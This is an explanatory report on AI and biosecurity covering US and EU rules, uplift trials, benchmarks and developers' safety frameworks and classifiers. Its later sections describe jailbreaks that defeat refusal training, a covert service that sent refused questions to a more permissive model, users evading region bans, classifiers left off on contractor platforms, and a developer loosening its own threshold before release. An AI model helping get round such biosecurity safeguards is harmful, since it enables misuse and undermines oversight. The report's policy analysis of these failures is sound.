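# AI developers, national law and biosecurity rules

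## AI in biology and the kinds of rule that apply to it

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) distinguishes biosecurity from biosafety. Biosecurity is the work of preventing people from making, acquiring or releasing harmful biological agents, whether deliberately or without authorisation, while biosafety concerns accidents. Most biosecurity rules cover physical things, such as dangerous microbes and the laboratories that hold them, and the grants that fund the work. Since 2023 the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have added their own rules, meant to keep people from using those models to make biological weapons. The two sets of rules are written by different bodies, bind different people and carry very different penalties, and they leave a good deal uncovered.

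Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or software can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a company that wants a laundry enzyme that works in cold water might use software to design a protein, order DNA that encodes it, and put the DNA into a harmless bacterium, which then produces the enzyme. Someone making a toxin would want the same kinds of software and the same kind of DNA order, so a rule that banned them would also block the detergent and many medicines. Rule-makers therefore try to identify the particular customers, sequences or questions that are cause for concern, and to allow the rest.

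### The types of AI system

A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns largely from text and can do many kinds of task. In biology, it can summarise papers, explain a laboratory method or help work out why an experiment failed. A biological AI model learns from biological data, such as protein sequences, DNA and the measured shapes of molecules. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts the structures of proteins. Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, can also write new sequences.

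The difference matters for safeguards, the measures a developer takes to prevent misuse of its model. A developer can train a chatbot to decline a request for help with a weapon because the wording of the request gives some evidence of its purpose. A DNA model receives a string of letters and returns a score or another string. Chan and colleagues point out that such a model has no representation of intent, so it has nothing to refuse. Its developer has to rely mostly on other measures, such as choosing the training data, checking the output and deciding who gets access. Developers of biological models are also more scattered. A few large companies train the leading general-purpose models, while one survey cited by Chan and colleagues counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries.

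AI agents make it harder to separate the two kinds of model. An agent is a model, usually a general-purpose one, with software that lets it split a job into steps and run other programs, which may include biological AI models. CRISPR-GPT, an agent system for gene editing, helped junior researchers plan and complete successful experiments. Claude has designed new proteins by itself, and laboratory tests confirmed that they bound to their targets.

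Automated laboratories extend the chain to physical experiments. Robots handle liquids and take measurements, and an AI model sometimes chooses the next experiment. Some are "cloud labs", where clients send instructions over the internet and machines at the provider's site carry them out. In one set of tests that Chan and colleagues describe, an older OpenAI model wrote scripts for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA with the expected sequences.

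To assess how much AI would help someone with bad intentions, researchers measure uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with an AI model than with other resources alone. Studies so far have found more uplift in computer-based tasks than in laboratory work. Chan and colleagues report no published case in which AI designed a new human pathogen and experiments then confirmed the design. In the closest result, researchers used the Evo models to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria rather than humans, and 16 of the resulting phages were viable.

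### From a design to an organism

A design on a screen is only information. Before it becomes an organism it passes through several hands, and the laundry enzyme shows whose.

The developer acts first, deciding what the model learns from, what tests it must pass and who may use it. If the developer releases open weights, publishing the model's parameters for anyone to download, run and alter, it loses most of its control over the model. Otherwise a model host, which may be the developer itself or a cloud computing company, runs the model on its own servers. The host can see how customers use the model and can limit or close their accounts. Chan and colleagues find that cloud companies do not consistently verify their customers' identities.

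A university or company that employs scientists is responsible for their laboratory and can review a risky project before it starts. A funder can refuse to pay for the project or attach conditions to the money. Some projects have no outside funder to satisfy. The detergent company, for example, is spending its own money.

The DNA supplier comes next. Many proposals concentrate on synthesis because it is the step at which a computer file becomes a molecule. The supplier can compare the order with known sequences of concern (stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins) and can check who the customer is. A laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA on the premises, may have no outside company checking the sequences it makes.

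Last, somebody has to put the DNA into a living cell and grow it. Scientists can do this in their own laboratory or use a cloud lab or a contract research organisation, a firm that does experiments for paying clients. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), notes that US biosafety-level requirements apply to cloud labs and contract firms only if they take federal money.

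Government can attach a rule to any point on this path, and what matters then is how strong the rule is.

### A ladder of rules by legal force

Six kinds of rule recur in this field, ranging from a company's internal commitments to legislation.

| Kind of rule | Whom it binds | Who can change it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company and, through its terms of use, its customers | The company, at any time | A customer may lose the account; the company risks bad publicity |
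| Industry standard | Firms that choose to adopt it | The industry body | Loss of standing with other firms; no legal penalty |
| Voluntary agreement with a government | The signatories | The signatories, any of whom can walk away | Political embarrassment |
| Funding condition | Those who accept the money | The government or agency that pays | Loss of the money, sometimes a ban on future grants |
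| Executive policy | Government departments; outsiders only through money or powers that a statute already grants | The president or government of the day | For outsiders, whatever penalty the funding terms or the statute provide |
| Statute | Everyone whom its terms cover | The legislature | Fines and, for some offences, prison |

The lowest tier of rules consists of developers' safety frameworks, published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues observe that developers judge their own compliance and face no consequences for withdrawing a commitment. They cite Anthropic, which in February 2026 replaced commitments to pause or stop with reporting and a roadmap for reducing risk.

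The best example of an industry standard comes from DNA suppliers. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to the mid-2000s, when private groups wrote screening software that gene synthesis companies could choose to use. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, now has a common protocol for checking sequences and customers. A supplier that never adopted the protocol has no obligation to the consortium and saves the cost of the checks.

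On 29 September 2026 six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Although the government is a party to it, the accord creates no legally binding rules, as *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of its terms as "police yourselves". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Outside audits would be a real addition to frameworks that companies have so far assessed themselves.

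Penalties become serious with funding conditions. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who takes federal life-sciences money to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. The policy goes into full force in October 2027 and does not apply to privately funded laboratories. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, a violation can mean immediate loss of funding and up to five years without eligibility for more. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. For a university this is probably worse than many statutory fines, but the ladder ranks rules by legal reach and permanence, not by the severity of their penalties.

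The same document also belongs one level higher because it is an instruction from the White House to federal agencies, and a later president can rewrite it. This happened to the previous screening framework, which dated from April 2024. In May 2025, an executive order told agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office. The replacement came out 15 months after the order's deadline. The reversal was quicker for AI developers. A 2023 executive order required companies working on powerful dual-use models to report to the government on training and testing, and a new president rescinded it in January 2025.

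A statute is harder to undo because the legislature has to vote again. The main US example in biosecurity is the law behind the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins. The law applies to private and public laboratories, whether or not they receive a grant.

A rule can change from one kind to another. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces DNA screening from a voluntary practice among suppliers to executive policy and then to bills before Congress. This process has taken about twenty years, and the bills have not yet become law.

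### Where AI developers stand on the ladder

At the US federal level, AI developers' efforts to prevent biological misuse rest on the three least binding kinds of rule: their own policies, standards they share with other companies, and promises to the White House. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress updated on 16 November, finds that no federal law establishes broad regulatory authority over AI. It also finds no single overarching federal law on biosecurity, and none with enforceable penalties apart from the Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents and toxins.

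Recent executive policy also mostly does not apply to AI developers. The White House issued new rules on high-risk biological research in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, as saying that "researchers, institutions and funders" will be responsible for evaluating and reporting such research. That list does not include AI developers. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even writing software that could help design new biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern" such as a country the government distrusts. The November policy on DNA puts its duties on suppliers and their customers. An executive order of June 2026 does address advanced AI models directly and invites developers to give the government access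 before release, but Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that this review is voluntary and limited to cybersecurity.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite a review by the research group Epoch AI of about 370 biological AI models, in which fewer than 3 per cent of the accompanying publications documented any safeguard. Some developers may have taken precautions without publishing them, but outsiders would find those hard to check.

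There is a reasonable case for placing binding rules on DNA suppliers and laboratories rather than on AI developers. A design has to be made into real DNA and tested before anyone knows whether it works, and the Congressional Research Service stresses that many AI-generated designs may not. But AI design tools can also make suppliers' screening less reliable. Chan and colleagues report that these tools have produced altered versions of proteins of concern that existing screening did not reliably catch. The researchers who found the weakness disclosed it responsibly, and revised screening did substantially better. Suppliers therefore need to update their screening regularly, partly to keep up with AI models.

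The European Union departs from the American pattern with a statute, the AI Act, which requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents. American companies that offer such models in Europe must also comply. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, whether the Act's rules for general-purpose models also cover specialised biological models depends on how broadly regulators interpret the definition. Within the United States, California and New York have passed their own laws on the largest developers, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

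## What studies show about AI's help with biological misuse

How far the law should bind AI developers depends partly on how much their models would help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Researchers can't test this directly, so they measure performance on related tasks. Some compare a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, with the scores of human experts. Others run uplift trials, which compare people working with AI models to a control group that has only the internet. Headline results range from no measurable help to a fourfold improvement, and much of that spread comes from the studies measuring different things.

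### Planning on paper, 2024

The first controlled trials tested knowledge and planning. OpenAI recruited 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, and let some of them use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-4 improved accuracy mildly at most, and that the difference was not statistically significant. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, had teams of researchers play hostile groups planning a biological attack, and randomly chose which teams could use an AI model as well as the internet. Plans made with and without the model did not differ significantly in viability.

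In 2024 these results were a fair argument against treating chatbots as an emergency. The models tested are now several generations old, so a legislator could not rely on either study for a claim about current models.

### Benchmark scores

The best-known benchmark in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory virology, many of them about why an experiment went wrong. Chan and colleagues report that when the test was published in 2025, the leading model scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists answering questions within their own specialities scored 22.1 per cent. The virologists' score looks low partly because an answer must pick out every correct statement from a list.

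Models have since increased their lead over experts. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers before release, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it scored 52.0 per cent, higher than any expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which covers testing in November, describes a highly capable model with mixed changes from its predecessors and no distinct jump in biological ability.

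Benchmarks were more useful to policymakers when models did badly on them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that developers could once help to rule out danger by showing that a model scored below experts. Now that models score above experts, the same tests provide little evidence of how much danger there is.

Newer benchmarks test whether AI can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents three kinds of computer-based biology task, and every agent beat the median human expert on all three. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents built on seven leading models could choose and run specialised biological software. Many agents scored around 80 per cent when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse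 when the question described a realistic project. Most could run the tools, though not consistently.

Writing a complete experimental plan is harder still for AI models. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) covers molecular cloning, the routine work of assembling and copying DNA. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, passed 27.0 per cent of the tasks that required a full protocol, and it failed 14 of those 50 tasks even after ten attempts. A model can therefore outscore virologists on difficult questions and still fail to produce a usable plan for an ordinary experiment.

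### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial of physical laboratory work took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. All participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence.

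Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the control group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. AI made no significant difference on this measure, which the researchers had registered in advance as their main one.

Other measures favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the controls, a gap just short of the usual standard for significance. The AI group also did so about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

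The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, but it cannot show that the models were no help. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the control group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one workflow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. The people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from, which gives some protection against bias.

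Specialists and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) had expected AI to help more than it did. Before seeing the results, they predicted completion rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. METR, one of whose researchers helped to run the trial, says that several people then lowered their estimates of current risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed fivefold uplift.

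### Novices at a computer

Also in February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues reported a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program. Most of them did a single coding task, either with or without AI.

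Novices' accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and just over 17 per cent with it. According to the study's summary, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. Novices with AI still got most answers wrong, though the problems were hard enough that many specialists did too. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 per cent with AI and 5.1 per cent without, while experts without AI scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison.

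On one benchmark, AI made no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because every participant had received the key scientific paper. If so, some of AI's benefit elsewhere came from helping people find the right literature quickly, which is real help but may matter less to someone who already knows where to look.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it relies on participants mentioning any difficulty and covers only the safeguards of mid-2025.

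### Why the results differ

The laboratory and computer studies used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models cannot explain the gap between the two studies. The kind of task probably explains more, because a participant can copy a model's answer into a form but has to keep cells alive in a laboratory. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, which is consistent with people learning some of these skills by watching.

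Digital and physical work are harder to separate than they seem, however. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks for one task that began with a choice of materials and method. They found that only 29 people in the AI group had started their last attempt with a choice that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 41 per cent of the 29 and a respectable rate for beginners. Many of the others had failed at the choice itself, which needed no laboratory skill, and the models had often given wrong advice about it. The original analysis had made hands-on work look like the obstacle because it counted 56 people as having requested the right materials.

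How much a model helps also depends on who uses it. On several of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks, models working alone beat novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 per cent and the assisted novices 25.3 per cent. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and heavier users of AI did no better at growing cells than lighter users. A trained biologist can ask more precise questions and is more likely to spot a bad answer. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices. Anthropic has reported in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, that AI helped biologists with doctorates write better plans. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, though these are harder to run because experts are hard to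 recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

Finally, new models appear faster than studies can test them. Developers released four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with badly worded questions. A repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift, but how much more is hard to guess. *BenchBench-Cloning* is a reason for caution, because GPT-6 Astra tended to skip checks that an experienced biologist makes routinely and a novice would not know to make. Its failures rarely came from missing basic knowledge.

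Developers' own trials have not filled the gap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which novices used either Reflection's Beam model or an existing model, Kimi K3, to write a plan, with no laboratory work. The trial was small and its result was not statistically significant. It also measured how much Beam adds to what another AI model offers, whereas the trials above measured how much AI adds to the internet. Reflection says that its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

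### The dispute over hands-on skill

These results relate to an older argument about tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. AI changes a great deal if the difficult part of making a weapon is finding information, and less if the difficult part is doing the work.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, makes the fullest case for the second view in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her main evidence is that a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, needed five years to make an anthrax weapon even though it had received detailed protocols and samples. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute that designed the weapon came to work with them. Adapting the process to the new site took three years of experiments.

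She argues that written instructions, including correct ones from an AI model, always leave something out. Some of the missing knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not realise they have it, and some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up. A beginner also lacks the background to tell a good AI answer from a bad one. Producing an agent is only an early stage, because making a weapon requires further work and different skills, and even well-resourced state programmes sometimes failed at this.

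Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and argue that language models can put into words what makes such projects succeed. In conversations with three models from 2024, they obtained what they judged to be accurate guidance on producing a live virus from synthetic DNA. These conversations don't show whether a beginner could use that guidance successfully.

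In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors (2026), all SecureBio scientists, object to grouping all laboratory skills under one label. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a protocol reliably and years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to harm do not require it. Basic competence is also common. US institutions awarded about 131,500 biology degrees in 2022, and some 7,500 students, including teenagers, enter an international competition in engineering biology each year.

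The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI, a much better result than the researchers had expected, which supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. Yet about 94 per cent of all participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even with the equipment and materials provided. No trial has covered the later stages, for good reason, so Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about them remains untested.

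Automation could eventually make part of the dispute irrelevant. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a plain-language request into a molecular biology experiment and run the instruments. The person making the request needs less practical skill, but people built the laboratory, prepared its materials and dealt with equipment failures. Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could use the laboratory to do anything dangerous.

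### What a law could rest on

Benchmarks are quick enough to run on every new model, so a law could reasonably use them to decide which models need closer study. A law that treated a high score as proof of danger would be hard to justify, because scores have been poor predictors of what novices achieve in a laboratory.

The laboratory trial's results do not justify a ban, but they do not justify exempting developers either, because they are compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chance of success at a task. They better support requiring regular trials. METR puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million and proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from individual releases, since developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it. The proposal assumes that developers can tighten safeguards after a bad result, which they cannot do for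 a model with open weights.

Zhang and colleagues' results support safeguards on computer-based help, where the uplift is clearest. The researchers go further and say that governments and developers must either show that released models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or add much stronger protections. Who should bear that burden of proof is a political choice that their data cannot settle. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who would place it differently, opposes regulation as a first response to a new technology. She would rather strengthen export controls and add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

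Some legislators treat the uncertainty as a reason to wait. METR advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

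## How AI developers' own biosecurity safeguards work

The largest AI developers decide how much protection a model needs by following their own safety frameworks. A framework sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The company tests each major new model, and its own staff judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, or if they cannot rule that out, the company adds safeguards before release. It then publishes what it found and did, usually in a system card. The company needs no outside approval for any of these steps.

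### Thresholds and tests

A threshold describes what someone could do with a model's help. Companies usually set one for known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. The definitions in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, are typical. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1 (for "chemical and biological"), if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit.

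Companies use benchmarks and small uplift trials to judge whether a model has reached either level. They also ask biologists to act as "red teams", who try to get dangerous help from the model and rate how useful it was. Anthropic does much of this testing on a version of the model without the usual safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, acknowledges that a high test score does not establish that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. The company therefore decides by what it calls a "holistic judgment". At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes this decision after reading the specialists' findings.

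### The safeguards a company can add

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has published a list of safeguards against biological misuse and their weaknesses. Several aim to limit the model's dangerous knowledge. A developer can filter material about weapons out of the training data or try to make a trained model "unlearn" a subject. Some of the Forum's members include this filtering in their frameworks. It is hard to filter out dangerous material without losing knowledge that vaccine researchers need, and a model may infer the missing facts from harmless ones. Unlearning may be reversible with modest effort.

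Developers also train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. This changes what a model tends to write but doesn't remove its knowledge, so a prompt written to defeat the training (a "jailbreak") sometimes works. Companies therefore add classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Making a classifier stricter helps it catch more dangerous material, but also makes it block more legitimate scientific work.

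Developers can also apply measures to customer accounts, such as looking for suspicious patterns over time, refusing service in certain countries, checking who users are, or releasing a model to a small group first. They must also protect the weights, because anyone who steals them can run the model without classifiers or account checks. OpenAI encrypts its unreleased weights, logs access to them and uses controls such as approval by more than one person.

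The Forum acknowledges that its members' frameworks name general techniques without specifying which ones suit biological risk. It does not say which combination is best, because researchers are still working out how well each measure resists attack. A company can therefore follow its framework and still have much choice about what it does.

### One model from test to release

Anthropic published the system card for its new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was the public version, with extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a few vetted partners could use it.

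For known weapons, Anthropic easily decided to treat Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model, as it had treated many earlier models. It would have needed compelling evidence to do otherwise. Mythos 5 scored 56 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts' average. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long planning tasks in virology, and Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. In a test of whether it could defeat DNA suppliers' screening, it scored below the lower of the company's two levels of concern.

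Novel weapons were much harder to judge. The strongest evidence that the model had reached CB-2 came from a crop-protection exercise. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and gave the pairs 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts in the relevant field, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that similar work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

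Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had "nullified" the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but the sample was only six pairs. All of them used the model, so there is no way to separate its contribution from the participants' own ability. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the time saved is the graders' estimate.

Mythos 5 also scored above the 90th percentile of 57 skilled people who had attempted a task that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Several red-team experts said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

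However, reviewers rarely considered the model's ideas new. The model tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and it sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but continued with it anyway. Anthropic also had five teams of three use the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and every plan had critical gaps.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It added that the model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. A model can do this and still fall below the threshold because CB-2 requires it to "substitute" for experts, and a model that makes experts faster does not necessarily replace them.

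Anthropic strengthened its safeguards by adding new classifiers to Fable 5. These blocked almost all questions about biology and, in Anthropic's own apps, passed them to an older and less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose a crude filter because waiting for a precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. As a result, even ordinary users' questions about symptoms or laboratory results could go to the weaker model. On 7 August Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier that cut these diversions by about 85 per cent in its tests.

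Fable 5 still diverted requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remained of little use for professional biology. Anthropic addresses this through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified professionals access to several Claude models, including Mythos, with more permissive safeguards. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* promises similar access for institutions with suitable expertise and governance. The Frontier Model Forum still lists identity checks as experimental, although Anthropic already uses them.

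Anthropic rated the remaining risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model. It acknowledged that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic reached the same conclusion on both thresholds for the next version, Mythos 5.1, again with "some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards.

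The US government intervened, but not through any step in Anthropic's framework. According to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page kept by the software vendor Bike4Mind, Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June after an export-control directive. Fable 5 was available again by August.

### The safeguards in use

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. In all five, people got around its ban on use from certain regions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". The company closed the accounts but withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* says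 it withheld the names partly because it was unsure of the scientists' aims.

The classifiers worked best on the subjects Anthropic had built them for. In one case they blocked all the requests that had first raised concern. In another, a researcher could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judges that the help was mostly clerical. But two projects on toxins went ahead largely unimpeded, and a more capable model drafted an entire grant application on a family of viruses in about an hour. The classifiers were meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and this work was done by experts and had plausible medical uses.

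Anthropic closed the accounts of one service that gave researchers covert access to Claude, but its operator was back within days. When Claude would refuse a question, the service sent it to another company's more permissive model. One company's strict safeguard may therefore move the work to a competitor. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably tell good purposes from bad ones in advanced research, and that only verified users should have the most powerful biological capabilities. The public has only Anthropic's account of these cases, and the company chose which ones to describe.

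In an earlier failure that was entirely Anthropic's own, its biological classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on the company's August risk report. An internal setting had switched off blocking and logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer.

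When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse. It still raised its estimate of the risk that its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The rud.is blog post on the disclosure, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), places that change in the category of known weapons. Anthropic's February report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company now thinks other similar problems are more likely.

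### How other companies' frameworks compare

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remains the foundation for its decisions.

In the newer document, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers. Tier 2, which is close to Anthropic's CB-1, covers models that give a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, which is sensible because a comparison with current tools would make each new model look less dangerous as AI spreads.

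To reach Tier 3, OpenAI's top tier, a model must either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, when connected to equipment, complete the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention. It does not have to replace an expert, so a model that enabled one to develop such a threat could reach Tier 3 but stay below Anthropic's CB-2.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. OpenAI promises not to release a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is higher than it accepts. It may consult outside experts but does not commit to doing so.

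Several senior officials can propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the legal department runs the process. The company presents important changes to a committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". It has 30 days after an update to publish the changes and its reasons, so the public may learn of a weaker threshold only once it is in force.

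Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI set different thresholds in the frameworks they published in 2025. Google DeepMind's threshold, in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, was whether a model gave people with low to medium resources enough help to add to expected harm "at severe scale". Internal governance bodies reviewed the company's response to models that met this threshold. In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta promised to withhold a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic scenario and to stop developing one that would uniquely enable it. Senior managers made the final decision.

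xAI took a different approach in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, which set a limit on how often the safeguards could fail. A model was to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. This is easier to check than a judgment about expertise, but it reveals little about how dangerous the remaining answers might be. All three companies kept the power to revise their own frameworks.

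### Who can move the threshold

A company that sets its own threshold, judges its own results and can rewrite the policy has many chances to reach the conclusion that suits it. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold is the clearest example. The Next Web reports that it used to cover a model that could "significantly help" threat actors. On 26 May 2026 Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold, saying that this would "better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later it published the Mythos 5 system card. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 without safeguards can "significantly uplift" well-resourced threat actors, so the model would probably have crossed the old threshold.

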